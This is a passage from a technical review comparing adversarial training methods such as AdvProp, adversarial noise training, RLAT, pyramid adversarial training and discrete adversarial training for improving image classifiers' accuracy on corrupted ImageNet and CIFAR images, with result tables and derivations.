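On CIFAR-10's small images, a network gained eight points of corruption accuracy without separate batch-norm layers, but this doesn't establish that the same is possible on ImageNet. On ImageNet-100, fully adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit gained only 0.2 points at its best radius, so it is not an equivalent replacement for AdvProp there. Kireev and colleagues did not run AdvProp on that dataset.

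Xie and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they also mixed clean and adversarial ImageNet images without separate layers.

| mCE on ImageNet-C | Ordinary | Mixed, one set of layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B6 | 60.6% | 55.8% | 53.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |

Mixing alone produces about two thirds of the improvement for B6 and half of it for B7. So the claim that separate layers aren't essential is partly true for large EfficientNets, but those layers still add two to three points.

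The separate layers matter more for smaller networks and ResNets, at least for clean accuracy. Mixing clean and adversarial images with a single set of layers lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 3.2 points and ResNet-200's by 1.4, whereas AdvProp raised both. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn to represent clean and adversarial images more alike. To test this, they took networks trained with AdvProp and classified clean photographs using the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones. This lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for B0 but only 1.9 for the larger B7.

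These comparisons all used a radius of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, a small radius made separate layers unnecessary, and it might reduce the harm of simple mixing for ResNets on ImageNet too. One could test this by training a ResNet-50 at 1/255 with and without the separate layers and comparing the two versions on ImageNet-C.

### Adversarial Noise Training

Rusak and colleagues let the adversary choose only the distribution of random noise, so it can't build up a pattern across the whole picture as an ordinary adversary can. The objective is

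$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

where $p_\phi$ is the noise distribution and $\phi$ are the weights of a small network, the generator, that produces it. The maximum now stands outside the average over images, so one distribution has to work against all of them.

The generator transforms Gaussian noise. In the basic version, it has four layers that process each pixel separately, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at any other. It can make the values more extreme or correlate the colours, but it can't produce lines or shapes. In the locally correlated version, one layer uses filters three pixels wide, which allows small specks that look somewhat like snow. A final step scales the noise to a fixed $\ell_2$ norm.

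Training starts from an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50.

1. Update the generator to raise the classifier's loss.
2. Build a batch in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator and 20% have noise from earlier versions of it.
3. Update the classifier on this batch, and return to step 1.
4. After every third of an epoch, discard the generator and train a new one from scratch against the current classifier.

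The earlier generators keep the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. Starting new generators prevents the adversary from getting stuck on one type of noise.

The learned noise is far larger than ordinary adversarial perturbations. Its length is 135 in the basic version, about the same as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 70 in the locally correlated version, whereas an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 allows a length of only about 6 on images of this size. The learned noise is also much more harmful than Gaussian noise of the same length. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies a typical image when the learned noise reaches a length of 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise.

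Rusak and colleagues compared their method with adding plain Gaussian noise to half the images, using the standard deviation that worked best on ImageNet-C. The noise column in the table gives the average of their rounded figures for the three noise types.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | All of ImageNet-C | Noise only | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 27% | 42.3% |
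| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 58% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise, basic | 76.0% | 51.1% | 65% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise, locally correlated | 76.1% | 50.4% | 64% | 47.0% |

The locally correlated version gains 11.2 points of corruption accuracy over ordinary training and loses no clean accuracy. But it beats tuned Gaussian noise by only one point overall and is no better on the twelve corruptions other than noise (47.0% against 47.1%), so the adversary adds very little besides robustness to noise. Even that benefit depends on replaying earlier generators. Without replay, the basic version falls to 48.9% overall and 46.5% on the non-noise corruptions, both below the results for Gaussian noise.

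The score on all 15 corruptions also overstates how well the method handles new corruptions, because the training noise resembles some of the test noise. Rusak and colleagues accept this for the basic version but argue that the locally correlated noise is different enough. Kireev and colleagues disagree because the generator passes some of its Gaussian input straight through to the output. The 4.7-point gain on the twelve non-noise corruptions is a safer estimate.

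Within that group, local correlation improves accuracy on some corruptions and reduces it on others. Compared with Gaussian noise training, it raises accuracy on snow from 35% to 39% but lowers it on zoom blur from 42% to 38% and on defocus blur from 47% to 44%. Compared with ordinary training, it raises accuracy on contrast from 39% to 41% and lowers it on fog only from 46% to 44%, whereas adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on fog to 6%.

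The basic method also raised the corruption accuracy of a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, from 42.1% to 50.3%. Excluding the noise corruptions, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 46.8%. Clean accuracy stayed almost the same.

### The LPIPS distance and its relaxation

Kireev and colleagues took a third approach, based on how different two images look instead of how far apart their pixel values are. Shifting a picture slightly sideways changes many pixel values, so the $\ell_2$ distance is large, but a person hardly notices. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), a measure that Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares what $n$ layers of a neural network compute from the two images:

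$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sqrt{\alpha_1\|\phi_1(x)-\phi_1(x')\|_2^2+\dots+\alpha_n\|\phi_n(x)-\phi_n(x')\|_2^2}.$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the list of activations that layer $l$ produces for image $x$. The network is already trained on ImageNet, and the weights $\alpha_l$ come from people's judgements about which images look more alike.

LPIPS tracks the severity of some corruptions better than $\ell_2$ distance does. On CIFAR-10-C, the average $\ell_2$ distance between clean and elastically warped images falls from 7.4 at the lowest severity to 4.8 at the highest, even though the corruption is meant to get worse. The LPIPS distance dips slightly at first but rises overall, from 0.17 to 0.20. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS correlates better than $\ell_2$ distance with an ordinary network's error rate on blur, weather and digital corruptions, but not on noise.

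Training against an adversary limited by LPIPS is slow. When a perturbation leaves the allowed region, PGD has to return it, and there is no formula for doing this with LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues had developed an approximation called Fast PAT, which took 9.4 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training.

RLAT avoids the problem by perturbing the activations directly. The derivation is easiest to follow with a distance that uses a single layer. Write the network as $h(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is everything up to that layer and $h$ is the rest. The adversary's problem is

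$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

Now give the change in activations a name, $u=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)$. The same problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta,\,u}\; L\big(h(\phi(x)+u),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|u\|_2\le\varepsilon,\;\; u=\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x).$$

The last condition requires that some altered image actually produces the change $u$. RLAT drops this condition:

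$$\max_{u}\; L\big(h(\phi(x)+u),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|u\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

The relaxed problem is an ordinary $\ell_2$ attack on the later part of the network, and shortening $u$ is enough to return it to the allowed region. The adversary can still make every change it could make before, so the relaxed maximum is at least as high as the original. It can also create activations that no image would produce, so the network may learn to resist changes that never occur.

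The full method perturbs the input image, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the ResNet's four main stages. Each training step has three parts.

1. Run the network on the clean image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at all six places.
2. At each place, form a perturbation that points along the gradient and has length $\varepsilon_l$.
3. Run the network again with all six perturbations added, and update the weights.

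RLAT measures distance with the network it is training, so the published weights $\alpha_l$ no longer apply. Kireev and colleagues instead set $\varepsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\frac{d_l}{d_{\text{in}}}\varepsilon$, where $d_l$ is the number of activations at layer $l$ and $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of input values. They chose this rule because it worked better than the alternatives they tried. RLAT is therefore only loosely tied to the perceptual distance that people's judgements helped define.

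### RLAT compared with plain $\ell_2$ training

| Training of ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |

RLAT does slightly better than plain $\ell_2$ training on both datasets. The difference on CIFAR-10 is probably real, since it is more than three times the standard deviation across RLAT runs, although Kireev and colleagues did not repeat the $\ell_2$ run. RLAT also does better with a wide ResNet, at 85.9% against 85.5%. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT and 1.3 hours with $\ell_2$ training. Fast PAT was much slower than RLAT and less accurate on corrupted images.

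The 0.4-point lead on ImageNet-100 is weaker evidence because the test set is small. RLAT is ahead at the three lowest severities but behind at the two highest, where more of the errors occur.

The results for individual corruptions don't fit the perceptual explanation well. On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT raises average accuracy on the three noise types from 81.6% to 84.8% compared with $\ell_2$ training, and accuracy on frosted-glass blur from 77.2% to 80.4%. Average accuracy on the other eleven corruptions is almost the same, at 84.4% for $\ell_2$ training and 84.3% for RLAT. But noise is the only group for which LPIPS tracks errors no better than $\ell_2$ distance. Perturbing activations may help simply because it regularises the network at several depths. RLAT is also slightly less accurate than $\ell_2$ training on fog (76.7%) and contrast (62.6%), where $\ell_2$ training was already weak.

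### Keeping clean accuracy

All three methods give up little or no clean accuracy. The table shows changes in percentage points relative to ordinary training.

| Method | Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp | ResNet-50, ImageNet | +0.8 | +6.5 |
| Adversarial noise, locally correlated | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0 | +11.2 (+4.7 without noise) |
| RLAT | ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
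| AdvProp | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | +8.3 |
| RLAT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −2.0 | +9.5 |

By comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that lost ten points on ImageNet-C also lost almost 15 points of clean accuracy. None of the three methods trains only on the strong pixel-level attacks that networks built for security usually face. AdvProp combines clean images with the usual kind of attack at small radii. Adversarial Noise Training uses much larger changes, but they are random and half the images stay clean. RLAT has no clean images in its batches but keeps its perturbations small.

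On CIFAR-10, small perturbations are enough for a large gain. On ImageNet photographs, the larger gains come from the two methods that keep clean images in training. That comparison isn't controlled, because the networks, numbers of categories and amounts of computation differ. But Kireev and colleagues tested Adversarial Noise Training on ImageNet-100 with their own ResNet-18, where it reached 57.7% on corrupted images, nearly nine points above RLAT. Training with Gaussian noise on half the images reached 55.2%, so most of this lead, too, comes from training on noise.

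Adversarial Noise Training also raises a question about AdvProp's explanation. Its noisy images differ from clean ones far more than AdvProp's adversarial images do, yet a ResNet-50 with a single set of batch-norm layers can train on both noisy and clean images without losing clean accuracy. If different statistics were enough to reduce clean accuracy, this ResNet-50 should have lost more of it than the ResNets that Xie and colleagues trained on a simple mixture of clean and adversarial images.

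Fine-tuning may explain why it did not. Rusak and colleagues started with a network that already classified clean images well and changed it slowly, while the ResNets in the AdvProp study trained on both clean and adversarial images from the start. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise from random weights than when they used fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-50 on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, with a single set of batch-norm layers, might therefore provide some of AdvProp's benefit with much less computation.

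## Do vision transformers gain when clean and adversarial images are mixed?

Mixing clean and adversarial images lowered the mCE of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C from 52.5% to 45.0%, a gain of about six points in corruption accuracy, and also raised its clean accuracy. The ordinary ViT-B/16 already had strong augmentation and regularisation, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the result. But the same method helped a ResNet-50 about as much, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the mixed objective rather than the transformer.

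Herrmann and colleagues ran these experiments and call their method pyramid adversarial training (PyramidAT). Two other methods also raise transformers' accuracy on corrupted images. One alters images through a learned codebook, and the other trains on adversarially chosen noise.

### A mixed loss without separate normalisation

ViT has no batch normalisation, so AdvProp's separate batch-norm layers don't apply to it. Herrmann and colleagues instead use the plain mixed loss, with an adjustable weight on the adversarial images. They apply RandAugment to each image before perturbing it.

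The usual attack perturbs an image to raise the loss for its true label, so the perturbation can carry a trace of that label. If attacks on herons all leave a similar faint pattern, the network can learn the pattern instead of the bird. With ViT, the usual attack led to label leaking, in which the network becomes more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Herrmann and colleagues avoid this by picking a random label for each image and perturbing the image towards it. If the attack on a heron aims for "teapot", any trace in the perturbation points to teapots and doesn't help the network identify the heron.

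### Perturbations at several scales

A pixel attack with a large radius can erase the object, and training on such images may harm the network. Brightening part of a picture also changes many pixel values, but it leaves the object recognisable. PyramidAT combines large changes to whole squares of the image with small changes to single pixels:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x+\sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}}m_s\,\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}(\delta_s)\Big).$$

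All pixels in a square of width $s$ share one value of $\delta_s$ for each colour channel. The limit $\varepsilon$ is 6/255 at every scale, and the multipliers $m_s$ then increase the magnitude of the coarser layers.

| Width of square | Squares in a 224-pixel image | Multiplier | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 49 | 20 | 120/255, or 0.47 |
| 16 pixels | 196 | 10 | 60/255, or 0.24 |
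| 1 pixel | 50,176 | 1 | 6/255, or 0.02 |

The coarsest layer can shift a whole region by almost half the range from black to full brightness. A pixel value of 100 might rise by 120 with its large square, fall by 60 with its smaller one and rise by 6 on its own, ending at 166. For comparison, Herrmann and colleagues also trained networks with an ordinary pixel attack of radius 4/255, which they call PixelAT. Both attacks target random labels.

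### Matched dropout

Researchers usually turn dropout and stochastic depth off for the adversarial images. In mixed training, each clean image then updates only part of the network, while each adversarial image updates all of it. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this helps accuracy on adversarial images but hurts it on clean ones. Their matched version draws one random configuration of dropout and stochastic depth and uses it for the clean image, the search for the perturbation and the adversarial image.

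| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 79.9% | 52.5% |
| Pixel attack, matched dropout | 80.4% | 47.7% |
| Pixel attack, no dropout on adversarial images | 79.4% | 51.5% |
| Pyramid attack, matched dropout | 81.7% | 45.0% |
| Pyramid attack, no dropout on adversarial images | 79.4% | 54.7% |

Without dropout on the adversarial images, a network trained with PyramidAT does worse than an ordinarily trained one on both clean and corrupted images, though it still does better on sketches and artworks. Whether adversarial images help a transformer with corruptions can therefore depend on whether dropout is applied to them, which other studies seldom report.

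### Random controls and larger images

Perturbed images might help simply because they add variety. Herrmann and colleagues tested this by training ViT-B/16 with random perturbations instead of adversarial ones. They then fine-tuned all the networks on images 384 pixels wide.

| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean, 224 pixels | mCE, 224 pixels | Clean, 384 pixels | mCE, 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
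| No perturbation | 79.9% | 52.5% | 81.4% | 58.2% |
| Random, pixel | 79.7% | 52.8% | 81.3% | 58.7% |
| Random, pyramid | 80.1% | 52.5% | 81.4% | 57.3% |
| Adversarial, pixel | 80.4% | 47.7% | 82.2% | 48.6% |
| Adversarial, pyramid | 81.7% | 45.0% | 83.3% | 47.8% |

At 224 pixels, the random perturbations don't improve mCE, so it matters that the perturbations are chosen adversarially. The random pyramid results also rule out the simpler explanation that shifting blocks of an image helps because it resembles some of the test corruptions. Extra computation is an unlikely cause too, since Herrmann and colleagues found that longer ordinary training did not improve ViT-B/16.

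Fine-tuning on larger images also degrades the adversarially trained networks less. Their mCE worsens by less than one point if they were trained with pixel attacks and by about three if they were trained with pyramid attacks, compared with almost six for the ordinary network. At 384 pixels, PyramidAT's mCE is therefore more than ten points better than the ordinary network's.

The benefit persists with more pre-training data. Herrmann and colleagues pre-trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K with and without adversarial images, then fine-tuned it on clean ImageNet images at 512-pixel resolution. Pre-training with pixel attacks lowered mCE from 46.7% to 43.3% and raised clean accuracy from 84.4% to 84.8%. Pyramid attacks lowered mCE to 40.9% and raised clean accuracy to 85.4%.

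Their headline mCE without extra data is 41.4%, but they got it by choosing the image preprocessing, fine-tuning and dropout that worked best on each test set, so 45.0% is a fairer estimate of what the method achieves.

Coarse perturbations help clean accuracy more than fine ones do, but reduce corruption error less. Perturbing only 16-pixel squares gave 81.2% clean accuracy and an mCE of 50.3%, while perturbing only single pixels gave 80.4% and 47.7%. Combining the two gave 81.7% and 45.3%, and adding further scales changed little. The pyramid perturbations are mostly low-frequency, and the network trained on them withstands low-frequency noise better than the one trained on pixel attacks.

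### The same method on other architectures

The second half of the paper applies both attacks to other networks, the most direct test of whether the benefit is specific to transformers. Discrete ViT is a transformer that also receives each image as a set of entries from a learned codebook. Herrmann and colleagues trained ViT-Ti, a very small ViT, with RandAugment at two strengths.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary → pyramid | mCE, ordinary | mCE, pixel | mCE, pyramid |
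|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% → 77.5% | 74.9% | 66.9% | 66.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9% → 81.7% | 52.5% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.3% → 79.3% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 52.9% |
| Discrete ViT | 79.9% → 80.4% | 49.4% | 48.9% | 47.3% |
| ViT-Ti, weaker augmentation | 63.6% → 65.5% | 79.2% | 74.5% | 74.3% |
| ViT-Ti, stronger augmentation | 64.3% → 65.6% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 74.7% |

Training with the pyramid attack lowers mCE by 8.1 points for ResNet-50 and 7.5 for ViT-B/16. MLP-Mixer has no attention, yet its mCE falls by 5.6 points, compared with only 2.1 for the attention-based Discrete ViT. ViT-B/16 improves more than ResNet-50 in relative terms (14% against 11%), but neither the absolute nor the relative gains suggest that the method needs attention.

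ResNet-50 did need different normalisation, and Herrmann and colleagues gave it AdvProp's separate batch-norm layers. In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied PyramidAT to a ResNet-50 without those layers. They got an mCE of 76.4%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The two groups' training recipes may differ in other ways, but the contrast agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that ResNets do badly when trained on a simple mixture of clean and adversarial images.

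Architecture seems to affect which attack works best. On corruptions, the pyramid attack is no better than the pixel attack for ResNet-50, but it is clearly better for ViT-B/16 and MLP-Mixer. This might be partly because its 16-pixel squares line up with the patches of ViT-B/16, so the adversary can shift each patch as a unit. But ViT-Ti, which has patches of the same size, gains almost nothing from using the pyramid attack instead of the pixel attack when trained with weaker augmentation.

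The ViT-Ti results also depend on the strength of augmentation. With weaker RandAugment, training with pixel attacks raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered mCE by 4.7. With stronger RandAugment, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and barely changed mCE. A small network already has trouble fitting ImageNet, so combining strong augmentation with adversarial training may regularise it too much. Herrmann and colleagues recommend tuning augmentation for adversarial training instead of reusing the setting that suits ordinary training.

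### Discrete Adversarial Training

Mao and colleagues' Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT) changes images in a space of "visual words" using VQGAN, a network pretrained to compress and rebuild images. VQGAN divides an image into small regions, represents each region by the closest of 16,384 visual words in a learned codebook, and draws a new image from those words.

1. Pass the image $x$ through VQGAN to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which looks almost the same.
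2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to $\hat{x}$.
3. Take one step of size $\alpha$ along this gradient, starting from the original image, which gives $x+\delta$.
4. Pass $x+\delta$ through VQGAN again. For some regions, the nearest codebook entry is now a different one.
5. Train the classifier on the resulting image.

Choosing the nearest codebook entry is not a smooth operation, so it has no useful gradient. DAT instead treats the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as equal to the original $x$ and applies the gradient for $\hat{x}$ directly to $x$. At the default step size, the attack changes 3.8% of the entries, or about 30 of the 784 (28 × 28) in a 224-pixel image. Training takes 3.5 times as much compute as ordinary training, but the finished classifier doesn't need VQGAN.

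Unlike PyramidAT, DAT uses no clean images in its basic loss. Mao and colleagues argue that it doesn't need them because its adversarial images are so similar to clean ones. When they compared the batch-norm statistics of a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial images, the correlation was typically about 0.95 for DAT, higher than for pixel attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 76.5% | 76.7% → 74.2% |
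| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% → 77.1% | 53.6% → 50.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9% → 81.5% | 54.5% → 44.7% |
| ViT-H, pre-trained by filling in masked images | 86.9% → 87.0% | 33.9% → 31.4% |

DAT helps ViT-B/16 about four times as much as ResNet-50, with or without DeepAugment and AugMix, two strong augmentation methods developed with corruptions in mind. About two points of ViT-B/16's ten-point gain may come from a weak baseline, since Herrmann and colleagues got 52.5% with ordinary training and a similar recipe. The much larger ViT-H improves no more than the ResNets do, but its training used DAT only during fine-tuning.

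The two networks also differ in which corruptions they handle better after DAT. The table gives accuracy after ordinary training, then after DAT. Some of the figures for the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 come from Rusak and colleagues, whose network has almost identical scores.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, average of three types | 26.7% → 30.7% | 59.5% → 70.7% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 26.8% → 33.7% | 43.0% → 49.8% |
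| Defocus blur | 38.8% → 37.2% | 47.9% → 55.1% |
| Fog | 45.8% → 41.5% | 61.6% → 69.6% |
| Contrast | 39.1% → 36.5% | 60.2% → 71.7% |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% → 41.1% | 57.2% → 65.2% |

ViT-B/16 gains accuracy on all 15 corruptions, and its gain on contrast is among the largest. ResNet-50 loses accuracy on fog and contrast, though far less than convolutional networks do under ordinary adversarial training. The difference could come from the architecture or from RandAugment, which includes contrast changes and was part of the ViT's training but not the ResNet's. Regular training on low-contrast images could lead a network to keep using faint patterns, even when an adversary makes them less reliable.

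For ResNet-50, choosing the replacements adversarially adds little. The mCE was 76.3% for reconstructed images with no replacement, 74.7% when 3.8% of the codebook entries were replaced at random, and 74.2% with adversarial replacement. Random replacement therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over plain reconstruction. Mao and colleagues ran this test only on ResNet-50, so adversarial replacement may matter more for ViT.

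### Adversarial noise for DeiT and Swin

Tian, Wu and colleagues, in *The Role of ViT Design and Training in Robustness To Common Corruptions*, adapted Adversarial Noise Training to transformers. In the original method, one generator produces the noise for every image. Their conditional version adjusts the generator to each picture. It holds 16 sets of filters, computes a weight for each set from the image, and uses the weighted sum:

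$$W(x)=w_1(x)K_1+\dots+w_{16}(x)K_{16}.$$

A dark photograph and a bright one can therefore receive different noise. Half the images in each batch stay clean. To save time, one pass through the network updates both the classifier and the generator, and the updated generator makes the noise for the next batch.

For DeiT-S, the small ViT, conditional noise training lowered mCE from 54.6% to 47.2%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Another 300 epochs of training without noise lowered mCE only to 52.3%, so longer training explains less than a third of the improvement. For DeiT-B, mCE fell from 48.5% to 40.7%.

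Tian and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 this way and report accuracy with and without the three noise corruptions. They used Gaussian noise for the ResNet-50 and speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter areas, for the transformers.

| Network | All of ImageNet-C | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2% → 51.3% | 42.3% → 47.6% |
| DeiT-S | 57.2% → 63.3% | 57.1% → 61.0% |
| DeiT-B | 62.1% → 68.4% | 61.3% → 66.5% |

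ResNet-50 gains twice as much as either transformer overall, largely because it did so poorly on noise without the method. On the twelve corruptions that aren't noise, the method removes about 9% of the errors of both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, and 13% of DeiT-B's.

As with convolutional networks, random noise provides most of the benefit. Random speckle noise raised the accuracy of DeiT-S by 5.1 points, and the conditional adversary added another point. On corruptions other than noise, speckle noise added 3.5 points and the adversary another 0.5. Herrmann and colleagues found that random perturbations don't help, but their random pixel changes were probably no larger than their pixel attack allows, a length of about 6 at most, while the noise here has a length of up to 80.

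Swin-B also needed design changes, so Tian and colleagues let neighbouring patches overlap and added small convolutions inside each block. These changes lowered mCE from 54.5% to 47.3% without any adversarial noise. (The paper gives a reduction of 12.7 points, which doesn't match its own scores and seems to come from subtracting the wrong column.) Conditional noise training then lowered mCE to 40.0% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.2 points. The design changes, which borrow from convolutional networks, therefore lowered mCE about as much as the adversarial noise did.

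### Repeats and successors

*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (Chiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) repeated PyramidAT on ViT-S/16 and found smaller gains. The paper labels its ImageNet-C scores mCE, but they look like plain error rates. If so, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 57.8% to 61.2%, about three points, compared with roughly six for ViT-B/16. This doesn't contradict the original result, because the network is smaller and the training recipe differs.

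Their experiments also show that adversarial images and ordinary augmentation partly substitute for each other. PyramidAT raised the clean accuracy of ViT-S/16 by up to 1.9 points with weak augmentation, but by at most 0.3 points with RandAugment and Mixup.

Chiang and colleagues then replaced the separate search for each image with a single pyramid pattern for the whole dataset, updated during training. This cut training time from 89 hours to 27, compared with 13 for ordinary training. Corruption accuracy rose to 59.6%, about half the full method's gain. The shared pattern is a much weaker attack than the image-specific ones, yet it raised clean accuracy slightly more. Strong attacks therefore don't seem necessary to improve clean accuracy, although they help more on corrupted images.

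Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), who include some of DAT's developers, tried to reproduce several methods in their toolkit paper, *EasyRobust*. Their ViT-B/16 trained with DAT had an mCE of 45.6%, close to the original 44.7%. They had less success with AdvProp on ResNet-50. Their network's mCE was 77.6%, slightly worse than with ordinary training, while the official AdvProp network's was 70.8% in the same tests. The gains from mixed training on ResNets evidently depend on details that are easy to get wrong.

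*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" more loosely, for fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on images with Gaussian blur or noise. Training on one of these corruptions neither improved nor harmed accuracy on the other. DAT's gains are much broader, covering all 15 corruptions even though it trains on none of them.

### Architecture or objective?

Researchers have applied ordinary, fully adversarial and mixed training to both ViT-B and ResNet-50. The fully adversarial and mixed training used the same pixel radius, 4/255. The fully adversarial results come from Liu, Dong and colleagues, and the ordinary and mixed results come from Herrmann and colleagues.

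| mCE | Ordinary | Fully adversarial | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.9% | 84.7% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B | 52.5% | 63.4% | 47.7% |

Fully adversarial training makes both networks about ten points worse than ordinary training, while mixed training makes both better. ViT-B leads ResNet-50 by 19 to 22 points under all three. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the recipes differ and attacks that target random labels tend to be weaker than attacks on the true label. Even so, the choice of objective changes mCE by almost the same amount in both architectures, 16 to 18 points.

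Training only on adversarial images helps little on ImageNet, even at a small radius. Mao and colleagues tested a public series of ResNet-50s trained at 14 settings. The best $\ell_2$ network had an mCE of 75.3%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training, and none of the $\ell_\infty$ networks beat ordinary training, even at a radius of 0.5/255. The small $\ell_2$ gain may not come from the adversarial perturbations, because a radius of 0.01, which barely changes an image, already gives the full gain. Training on a mix of clean and adversarial images with separate normalisation improved ResNet-50 by eight points.

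Chiang and colleagues tested the effect of the training objective within one architecture by removing the clean images from training in their version of PyramidAT. Accuracy on clean images fell from 80.3% to 78.1%, below the 79.8% achieved with ordinary training. They did not repeat this test on corrupted images.

Architecture still affects how mixed training must be set up. ResNet-50 seems to need separate batch-norm layers for clean and adversarial images, while ViT-B/16 can use a single set of weights as long as dropout is the same for both. The main evidence for a larger difference between the architectures is DAT, which helps ViT-B/16 on every corruption but ResNet-50 on only some. That evidence comes from one research group, and the ViT was trained longer and with heavier augmentation than the plain ResNet-50.

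## How does adversarial training compare with augmentation and pre-training?

Good augmentation raises accuracy on corrupted images more than adversarial training does, and it usually takes less compute. Pre-training on a larger image collection also improves robustness a great deal, including robustness to changes in viewpoint and background, which adversarial training reduces. Adding small adversarial perturbations to strong augmentation can still raise corruption accuracy by one or two points.

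### Augmentation methods on one network

The fairest comparison keeps the network fixed. Rusak and colleagues tested several ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C, including two trained with well-known augmentation methods.

Stylised training comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who had found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. A program repaints each training photograph in the style of a painting. This keeps the shapes but removes the original texture, so the network has to learn from shape.

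AugMix, by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, makes varied images that still look fairly natural:

1. Copy the image several times and put each copy through a short random chain of operations, such as rotation or posterisation (which reduces the number of brightness levels).
2. Average the altered copies with random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original image.

If $T_i$ is the $i$-th chain, the result is

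$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\,T_i(x),$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The full method makes two such images and adds a consistency penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares the network's category probabilities for the original and the two mixtures, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, with their average $\bar p$:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|\bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|\bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(p_3\|\bar p)\big].$$

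KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero when all three predictions agree.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | All of ImageNet-C | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Stylised images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
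| Adversarial noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Tuned Gaussian noise beats AugMix by a point overall, but only because it overlaps with the noise types in the test. On the twelve corruptions that aren't noise, AugMix leads by more than three points.

AugMix also overlaps somewhat with the test corruptions. It excludes operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, but it does posterise images, and Rusak and colleagues point out that posterised images look similar to JPEG-compressed ones. Mintun and colleagues found that augmentations tend to work best when they resemble the test corruptions. But the overlap would have to be very large to explain AugMix's 18-point lead over adversarial training on the corruptions other than noise.

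AdvProp performed better than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table. It reached 48.0%, about the same as AugMix, but needed seven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Stylised images and Adversarial Noise Training help more together than either does alone. Excluding the noise corruptions, stylised images alone add 4.3 points, locally correlated adversarial noise alone adds 4.7, and the two together add 8.3. The combination lowers clean accuracy by two points, perhaps because only a quarter of the images in each batch are unaltered.

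### Adding adversarial training to augmentation

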